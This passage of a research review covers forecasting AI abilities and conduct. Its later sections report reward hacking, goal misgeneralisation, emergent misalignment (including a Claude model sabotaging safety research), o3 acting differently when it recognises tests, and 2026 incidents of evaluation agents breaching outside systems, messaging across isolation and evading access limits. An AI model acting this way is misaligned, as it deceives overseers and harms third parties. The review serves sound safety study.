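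The researchers caution that their data come from two projects that may share unknown biases, and they claim only that scaling laws for tasks are unreliable under current practice. They point out that neural networks were notoriously hard to train until people learned how to set them up, and that scaling laws may similarly become more reliable. The 39% is a share of one collection of tests, not the probability that someone could forecast the next important ability.

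Two models with the same loss can be good at different things, which makes prediction harder. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With equal computing power, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on a set of reasoning problems. Ordinary loss counts every token equally, although a token that completes a calculation is probably better evidence of mathematical ability than the word "the". Ge and colleagues learned a weight for each token and used the weighted loss to predict scores, fitting on small models and testing on larger ones from the same families. They report mean squared errors on the order of 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3 percentage points. Because the weights are learned from existing models' scores on existing tests, the method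 helps predict known abilities but not ones that nobody has thought to test.

### Emergence and the choice of metric

Some abilities appear in larger models when smaller ones showed no sign of them. This is called emergence, and it has attracted the most attention because of what it would mean for safety. Wei and colleagues documented many examples in 2022. If these examples are what they seem, developers can't tell from testing a small model whether a larger one will have such abilities.

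In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps resulted from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task has answers ten tokens long, and the model gets credit only if every token is correct. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.001 to 0.006, 0.028, 0.107 and 0.35.

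On a test with 100 questions, the two weakest of these five models would probably get nothing right, and the strongest would get about 35. Someone who looked only at the final scores would report that the ability had appeared suddenly, even though the models' improvement on individual tokens made it predictable from the start.

The jump still matters in practice. A ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so people who need phone numbers go from having a useless model to having a fairly useful one. But the jump is easier to forecast if someone has chosen the right smooth measure in advance and that measure keeps improving at the same rate.

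A smoother metric doesn't remove every breakthrough. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that, by Schaeffer's count, 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent. They offer chance in training as another explanation. The initial parameters and the order of the data are random, and researchers usually train just one model of each size, so they can't see how much the outcome varies between training runs.

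Zhao and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 runs at each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful group became the larger one. A researcher who trained only one network of each size would most likely have seen a sudden improvement, although with some random starts the scores would have risen in a nearly straight line as size increased.

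The runs still clustered into two groups when measured by the highest loss on any token in the answer, which varies continuously, instead of by exact match.

They found something similar in real language models. Training these from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the last layers and continued training, 80 times for each mixture of data. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When MMLU examples made up 10% of the training data, some runs of the smaller model scored near zero, because they never produced an answer in the right format, while the rest reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Every run of the larger model scored roughly 25% or better. The loss on the training data as a whole varied smoothly from run to run and did not show the split in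 the smaller model's scores.

There was also a real threshold in depth. Networks with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly once a network was deep enough. But the first successes came well below the size at which most runs succeeded. In a plot of single runs, an ability can therefore seem to emerge at a much larger size than the one at which it first becomes possible, and a few repeated runs at small sizes might reveal it early.

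This evidence comes from toy networks and partly rebuilt small models, and nobody knows how much outcomes vary between training runs of the largest models. If they vary as much, a forecaster needs to predict both the chance that a model will acquire an ability in training and how good it will be if it does. Estimating that chance takes many runs, and a company that trains its leading model once has only one.

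### Formulas with bends, and networks that forecast networks

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible formula for irregular curves. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the formula smoothly joins several such lines at points called breaks. Further terms allow for overfitting, which happens when a model trains on the same data too often, and for badly chosen hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers fix before training starts. The formula can therefore follow curves that reverse direction, which the standard law cannot.

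The researchers fitted the new formula to part of each dataset and measured its error on the rest. For the language-model runs behind the Chinchilla law, its typical error in the loss was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the standard formula. Of all the formulas compared, it extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tests and 8 of 9 language tests, with typical errors of up to about 4% on the image tests and 2% on the language tests. These are errors in the loss or the rate of wrong answers, as a percentage of the true value.

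A flexible formula may fit existing data but fail to predict a later break in the curve. Caballero and colleagues tested for this with a puzzle in which a network sees 40 bits and must work out whether an odd or even number of 4 particular bits are switched on. Networks show no visible progress on this puzzle for the first few hundred training steps and then suddenly learn it. The formula extrapolated the curve accurately, but each data point was an average over more than 100 runs. The team then simulated noiseless data, equivalent to averaging infinitely many runs, and found that the formula could predict beyond a break only if some of the fitted points lay close enough to it. Averaging more runs would therefore not help a forecaster whose data end far before the break. Such breaks are not confined to puzzles, since even networks simple enough to solve mathematically can learn in stages.

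Hu and colleagues forecast the performance of neural networks with another neural network instead of a formula. They trained this predictor, which has 19.5 million parameters, on the public records of 144 training runs. It takes as input a model's scores during the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens, and it predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. On 66 tasks, its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the model's true future loss. The predictor correctly identified which of two models would end up better at a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the formula.

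The predictor also handled unfamiliar models better than the formulas did. It had learned from models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, but it still worked on models with up to 12 billion and on one with a different architecture. The formulas' errors on those models were about four times as large as on familiar ones. About nine-tenths of the improvement over the S-shaped formula came from replacing it with a network that uses the history of a model's scores, and the rest came from using information about individual tokens.

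Unlike OpenAI's forecast, Hu and colleagues' method requires the first fifth of the large model's own training run, by which time the developer has already decided to build it. The method also covers only multiple-choice and similar tasks so far. The predictor is itself exposed to distribution shift, because it learned from past training runs and has no data from runs unlike those.

### How small can the experiments be?

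Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that when scaling laws fitted to small models are unreliable, the reason is that researchers have not tuned those models well enough, not that the laws only hold for big ones. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, fitted the standard law and tested it on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no law was visible. With 16 it was still too faint to estimate, with 64 it appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it became accurate.

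Small models need a careful search for settings because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within a small margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A careless search therefore worsens the results of small models more than those of large ones, which distorts the slope of any line fitted to them. A careful search is feasible because training one model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

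The law then held when extended to models roughly ten times larger. Predicting further was harder because a forecast for a very large model depends almost entirely on E, which is difficult to estimate from small models. E adds the same amount to every model's loss, but in small models the other two terms are still large and hard to separate from it. Its estimate varied greatly between independent samples of 128 runs per size. This affected a comparison between two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that differ in where they rescale the signal between layers. If each version could have its own E, the newer one was ahead at every size tested, but the older one was predicted to overtake it eventually. If both shared the same E, the newer version was predicted to stay ahead. The researchers couldn't tell from the small models which assumption was right,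 and they preferred the newer version partly because it was easier to tune.

*Small-Scale Experiments* does not claim to predict particular abilities. It relies on evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities when trained on the same data. This is consistent with what Ge and colleagues found when the data differed. Such evidence is enough for choosing between two architectures, but it helps little when a company changes its training data between generations of models.

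### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

All the laws so far describe the first stage of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to make the gains from reinforcement learning predictable too. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the processors used for training) and fitted the share of problems solved with an S-shaped curve:

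R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate and R_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s = 2, close to the value for the team's best method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

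In the main test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The results stayed close to the predicted curve. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repetitions of a shorter run gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02, but this measures chance variation in the fit, not the error in extrapolation.

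The curves also showed that some methods scored higher at first but had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose by early scores would have picked the worse method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain nobody could have derived from a model's size and data.

The range of these forecasts is still short. Khatri and colleagues extended their curves by a factor of two or three, while OpenAI claimed a factor of 10,000 for loss. They predicted results on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the dataset used for training, so the test involved new questions but no real distribution shift. They also restricted their claim to stable methods. They saw improvement on one mathematics competition from outside that dataset, but left largely open how well the gains carry over to other tests.

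### A trend that changed slope

People forecasting when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work often plot ability against time rather than computing power. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes.

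Over 2019–2025 the horizon doubled about every 207 days, a rate that seemed steady. But when METR fitted only the more recent models in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17.

One plausible reason for the change is the growth of reinforcement learning and of computing power used at inference, which a trend line based only on dates doesn't account for.

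The newer slope is based on fewer models over a shorter period, and it depends on the start date the analyst chooses. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days but still much shorter than 207. In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months, using a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic estimated about four months in June.

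Since then the trend has become hard to measure. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them take people that long. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Until METR has longer tasks, growth in the time horizon could speed up again or level off without showing in the data.

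## Can the conduct of a more capable model be predicted from weaker ones?

People can plot time horizons because they can usually agree on whether a model has finished a task. Loss also has a standard definition, and tests have answer keys. Conduct is harder to plot because researchers have no agreed unit for how honest a model is or how readily it exceeds its instructions. Two models that each fail 5% of their tasks look identical on a performance chart, even if one leaves its work half done and the other deletes the customer's files and reports success.

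The actions that matter most may also be very rare. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million requests. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of showing it, while a service that handles a billion requests would see it about 1,000 times on average. A forecast of conduct has to account for such rare failures, even though they barely change average performance. A more capable model can also do things that no weaker model could, and weaker models then provide no examples to extrapolate from.

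### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a way to measure how models fail as well as how often. Many accounts of dangerous AI involve a system that pursues the wrong goal consistently and with great skill. One of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less consistently, like a "hot mess". To find out which kind of failure is more common, the team gave models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

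error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has bias but no variance. The team defines error-incoherence as variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when all the errors are consistent, to 1, when they are all random.

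Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves. Suppose a weaker model has an error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 0.25. Its variance is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, which leaves 0.30 for squared bias. A stronger model has an error of 0.20 and an error-incoherence of 0.60, so its variance is 0.12 and its squared bias is 0.08. The total error halves because squared bias falls by almost three-quarters, while variance rises slightly and now makes up most of the remaining error.

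The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general exam questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions such as whether a model would accept being shut down. The team sampled at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and exam questions, they used 10 different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each set. The leading models could also express uncertainty by giving a probability for every option instead of choosing one.

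The clearest result was that the models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held across all the models and types of task. Long reasoning often means a hard question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were much more incoherent in the attempts that were longer than the median than in the shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

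Size had no such uniform effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Results were broadly similar for Gemma 3 and Llama 3, except that Llama 3's errors on the hardest MMLU questions did not become less consistent.

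In a more artificial experiment, the team trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seem to have learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

A larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more, because variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But an agent can't use averaging for actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

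### Does this tell us how future systems will fail?

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper defines incoherence as the share of error due to variance, which doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" but would hardly ever make a mistake. The essay also argues that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent or stayed equally consistent as models grew. It gives little weight to the small imitation networks, because their bias came from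 a lack of ability and so isn't evidence about whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

One of the researchers replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. In its revised post, the team describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, but still defends the finding about length and the general idea that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

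The formula the team used for software repairs shows why the name matters. A unit test, which checks one small piece of a program, either passes or fails. If it passes in a share p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals p, the pass rate. If a model's pass rate rises from 30% to 90%, its error-incoherence triples.

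Researchers could use the same formula to score how safely a model behaves. An agent that sabotages its user's work in one run out of ten would have an error-incoherence of 0.9, even if each act of sabotage was deliberate and skilful. The score depends on whether a model fails in the same way each time it tries. People who worry that a model will have a wrong goal are concerned with whether it acts with a purpose during any one attempt, which the score doesn't measure.

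Even the finding about length has a rival explanation. On some questions, a short argument may make only one answer plausible, while longer arguments can support several. Such questions would lead any competent reasoner to more varied answers on longer attempts.

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones can complete much longer tasks. Errors on tasks of a given length must therefore have become rarer, but the share of the remaining errors that are random could have risen or fallen. The study gives good reason to doubt that short tests will show how an agent behaves over a long task, but much weaker reason to think that very capable systems will be too erratic to pursue a wrong goal.

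Hägele and colleagues also say that the targets in their tasks had no serious flaws. They worry that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, consistent error would come to dominate, because a stronger model would get better at pursuing that objective. Older experiments with game-playing and control systems show how this can happen, and how a wrong goal can go unnoticed even when the objective is right.

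### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end in training. The agent became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

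This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the goal it pursues there isn't the one its designers intended. The reward was sound, but during training "get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same actions. Observing the agent in those levels for any length of time could therefore not have shown which goal it had learned. A less skilled agent would have been even less informative, since it would have died before reaching the end.

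The failure became rarer when the coin's position varied more in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that modest variation was enough. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different learning method, in which the agent kept learning in new levels without receiving any reward information there. The agent pursued the coin, even though the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the original training levels.

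The prediction that more varied training would produce a goal that transfers better was correct in this case. But the researchers knew which two goals they wanted to tell apart, so it was easy to think of moving the coin. With a general-purpose assistant, nobody has a complete list of the goals that would have produced the same good behaviour in training.

### Flawed rewards and sudden changes

Greater capability matters more directly when the reward itself is flawed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards and measured how well the agents did on the true ones. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' networks, which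 differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five it fell suddenly, at a threshold where the agents switched to a different strategy.

One of the thresholds appeared on a simulated motorway, where the agent controlled a car trying to join the traffic from a slip road. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge.

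A made-up example shows why this raises the reward. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If the car merges and everyone drives at 90 km/h, the average speed is 90 km/h. If it stops and the others drive at 100 km/h, the average is 19 × 100 / 20 = 95 km/h, so the reward is higher even though one car never merges.

While the agents were weak, average speed was a good stand-in for short journeys, because the easiest way to raise it was to drive well. Someone who tested only those agents would have approved the reward. Fitting a trend to their results would not have predicted the failure, as Pan and colleagues point out, because the harmful strategy was absent below the threshold. Garrabrant had described this kind of failure in general terms four years earlier. The experiments showed that it happens in practice and can happen abruptly.

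In the other four cases, the true reward did not fall as capability rose. In one version of Riverraid, agents were rewarded for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so the two rewards rose together. But a few agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level and let it survive there without doing anything.

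The researchers chose flawed rewards to study failure, so these proportions don't estimate how often real rewards will fail. The simulations were also small. But the result makes good behaviour by weaker agents less reassuring when the training reward only approximates what people want, as it usually does with language models.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a model on one task changed its conduct in a way that had little to do with that task. They gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, a small amount of further training (fine-tuning) on examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

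The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. These answers included harmful or violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The researchers made further datasets to find the cause. Training on similar code without the flaws did not have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the code had flaws but the user had asked for them, for example to study them in a computer security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also notes that the problem did not arise with either of these harmless datasets. So insecure code was not enough by itself. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant giving it to someone who didn't know about the flaws.

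Evans, who directs the non-profit Truthful AI, told 80,000 Hours in the summer of 2026 that weaker models from OpenAI and other developers had shown much less emergent misalignment on the insecure-code data. He thinks this is partly because a model has to understand why the behaviour is bad. It must recognise that the code is flawed, that the user didn't ask for the flaw and that the user may come to harm. A weaker model may not recognise anything unusual about the code.

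If Evans is right, greater understanding made the same training data more harmful. In his 2025 talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, he also reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. A developer who had first tried the dataset on a weak model as a precaution could easily have concluded that it was safe.

However, the relationship with capability doesn't always hold. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found the effect in models of various sizes and families after training on harmful material about sport, medicine or finance. In one set of experiments, the rates of misaligned answers were 9.5% for sport, 16% for medicine and 21.5% for finance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on similar material, asking each 168 questions outside its training topic, eight times per question. It found rates of 27.3% for sport, 26.8%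 for medicine and 34.5% for finance. These rates depend on the questions and the training settings, so the difference between the two studies doesn't show a trend. But weaker models can become misaligned too if the bad behaviour is easy enough for them to recognise.

Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted this result. His team also ran a small survey that asked people to guess the result, and the respondents didn't expect it. A small survey can't show that nobody could have foreseen the effect, but the theories people held at the time evidently didn't predict it.

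The explanations came afterwards. One is that a language model plays the part of an assistant, and fine-tuning changes that character. The text a model first learns from describes many people who are generally bad, and probably very few who are honest and kind except when they write Python code. The model may therefore find a generally bad character more easily than any other that fits the new examples. Evans says this is not a full explanation, partly because networks can also learn very specific habits. Nature Asia says it is still unclear how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to another.

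Nobody predicted the original emergent misalignment result, but it has been a useful guide to later ones. According to Evans, researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model with more realistic reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also developed unrelated kinds of misconduct. When they used it to help with safety research on a real codebase, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. This links emergent misalignment to flawed rewards. The harm from a badly scored task may spread beyond that task, so measuring how often a model cheats can understate the damage.

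Evans gave another example, which did not come from an experiment. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer dangerous requests so that staff can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Some of Anthropic's turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which the company had not intended and did not know about while it was using the models internally.

Emergent misalignment also shows that errors with a common cause can have high error-incoherence. Evans stresses that the training makes a model misaligned only some of the time. Given the same question twice, it may answer helpfully once and malevolently the next time. If it gave a misaligned answer to every question 20% of the time, the squared-error formula would put its error-incoherence at 0.8. Most of its error would count as random, although the bad answers had a common character and cause.

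### Forecasting rare behaviour

Behaviour that appears once in 100,000 requests may not show up until a model is in public use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour from smaller tests in which it did not appear.

Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that it usually refuses might produce a harmful answer one time in 1,000. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They can estimate it, even when every answer they have seen was harmless, by sampling many answers to the request or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

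They then look at the most dangerous requests in the test. Most of the risk usually comes from these, and their probabilities tend to follow a regular pattern. If p is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, then

−log(−log p) = c + k × log n

where c and k are constants. The team fits the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it to larger values of n. In practice this means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

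Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Using natural logarithms, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be 3.07 at one request in 10,000 (a probability of 4.6%) and 2.05 at one in 100,000 (12.9%). A developer who tested 1,000 requests and found none with more than about a 1% chance of a harmful answer could therefore expect public use to include a request with more than a 10% chance.

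Small risks can also add up when no single request is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a 0.001% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

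The team also forecast misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice under any set of instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned choice more likely than the other one. The simpler method's average errors were 12 points overall and 18 in those cases.

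These are good results for rare conduct, which looked like the hardest kind to predict. But each forecast predicts how the same model will behave over more requests, not how a stronger one will behave. The method also assumes that requests in public use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that assumption fails. They note that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it as its abilities grow. Both are more likely after a capability jump. They suggest running the forecasts continually during public use, which would at least keep the sample up to date.

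### When the model recognises a test

Forecasts from tests also assume that a model acts the same way whether or not it knows it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study that casts doubt on this assumption. They trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

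The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test of alignment. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

A simple calculation shows how this could mislead someone who compares generations of models. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misconduct will be 1%. Suppose its successor has the same disposition but recognises 98% of tests. Its measured rate will be 0.1%. Anyone comparing the two results would see a tenfold improvement in conduct, when the successor had only become better at recognising tests.

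Researchers can partly check for this while models reason in readable text. Evans says that current models are not very strategic and often write down a plan to deceive the user before carrying it out. In his example, a model wrote that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. But models don't always reveal such plans, and they are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. Evans is unsure how long this check will remain reliable. He finds it somewhat encouraging that even very capable models still seem bad at controlling which thoughts they write down.

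### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its AI agents' computer security skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation was scored.

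At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The evaluations went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India.

These incidents all happened in testing or training, often on tasks that called for hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents would do such things in ordinary use. But they weaken the assumption that testing is a safe way to learn how agents behave. And even a perfect record of how each agent behaved alone would not have shown what hundreds of them would do once they could communicate.

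Pan and colleagues had warned in general terms that more capable agents would find ways to exploit their scoring, and METR's account of the agents' motive fits that warning well. But Pan and colleagues didn't predict which generation of models would do it, how many agents would take part or that another company would be the victim.

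## Are there laws of neural-network training that hold at every scale?

Engineers predict whether a bridge will stand by using laws of mechanics that apply to bridges of any length and have known limits, not by extrapolating from older bridges. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that there will be a theory of this kind for neural networks and that parts of it already exist. They call it learning mechanics because training moves a network through the space of possible parameters much as forces move a body through physical space.

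Because the theory's predictions would follow from the way training works, they should hold for any system whose training fits its assumptions.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become simpler when their width (the number of units in each layer) or depth (the number of layers) goes to infinity. Some overall measurements follow short formulas, as the loss does in scaling laws. Researchers have begun to separate the effects of different hyperparameters. Finally, networks with different designs and data often develop similar internal structure, which suggests a common cause.

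One of the short formulas concerns the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it bends as the parameters change. Near a minimum with curvature c, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01 and c is 190, the multiplier is −0.9, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. If c is 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and the overshoots grow. The threshold between shrinking and growing overshoots is a curvature of 2/η, which is 200 here. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there, across several architectures and learning rates.

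Theorists can explain why the curvature stops rising there, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks. They understand scaling laws less well. No theory reliably predicts the exponents from the data and the architecture, so these laws are still empirical fits.

Simon and colleagues also set seven requirements for the finished theory. It should start from the basic facts of training, make quantitative claims and pass experimental tests. It should describe the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights in a single account that is simple enough to give insight. It should help engineers and safety researchers. It should also be "humble", meaning that people should learn its limits along with its laws.

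Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. Weak theories usually have the opposite problem, that they may fail for larger systems, but an approximation that treats a network as infinitely large should become more accurate as networks grow. Many theorists assume that real networks approximate infinite ones, as a weather model's grid approximates the atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that a general benefit from finite size that can't be had any other way would refute it.

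However, a model may become more capable without becoming larger, for example because its developers changed the training method. The theory of infinite networks may not hold for training methods that it doesn't describe.

### Sudden learning from a smooth law

The deep linear network is one of the best-understood solvable cases. It has several layers but omits the nonlinear step that ordinary networks apply at each unit, so it can compute only linear functions and would do badly on hard tasks. Its training is still nonlinear because the layers multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such networks learn.

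They divided the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent components. In data about animals, a strong component might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one robins from canaries. Each component has a strength s, which anyone can calculate from the data before training starts.

Take a network with two layers of weights. For a given component, let a be the strength of the connection into the hidden layer and b the strength of the connection out of it. The network has then learned the component to a strength of u = ab, and gradient descent changes the connections according to

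τ da/dt = b(s − u)  and  τ db/dt = a(s − u)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate and s − u is how much the network still has to learn. Each connection changes at a speed that depends on the other one, so almost nothing happens while both are tiny. If they start out equal, the two equations combine into

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

A network with a single layer would follow τ du/dt = s − u instead and learn fastest at the start. With two layers, u follows an S-shaped curve. If it starts at a small value u₀, it reaches half of its final strength at

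t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Suppose τ is 1,000 steps, two components have strengths of 4 and 1, and both start at one millionth. The strong component reaches half strength after about 1,900 steps and climbs from 10% to 90% in about 550 steps. The weak one is still at 0.3% at step 4,000 and reaches half strength after about 6,900 steps. The loss therefore drops around step 1,900, barely changes for more than 3,000 steps and then drops again.

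The formula predicts the second drop in the loss before training begins, because s comes from the data and u₀ from the starting weights. Nobody could predict the drop by extending the flat part of the loss curve. But while the weak component is still too small to affect the loss, it grows by a factor of about 7.4 every 1,000 steps, so someone who could measure u directly could work out s from this growth and forecast the drop.

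Increasing a network's size can also produce jumps in what it learns. A hidden layer with ten units can hold only the ten strongest components, so a network with an eleventh unit will learn one more. On a test of the eleventh component alone, this would look like emergence, although the data determine in advance which component comes next.

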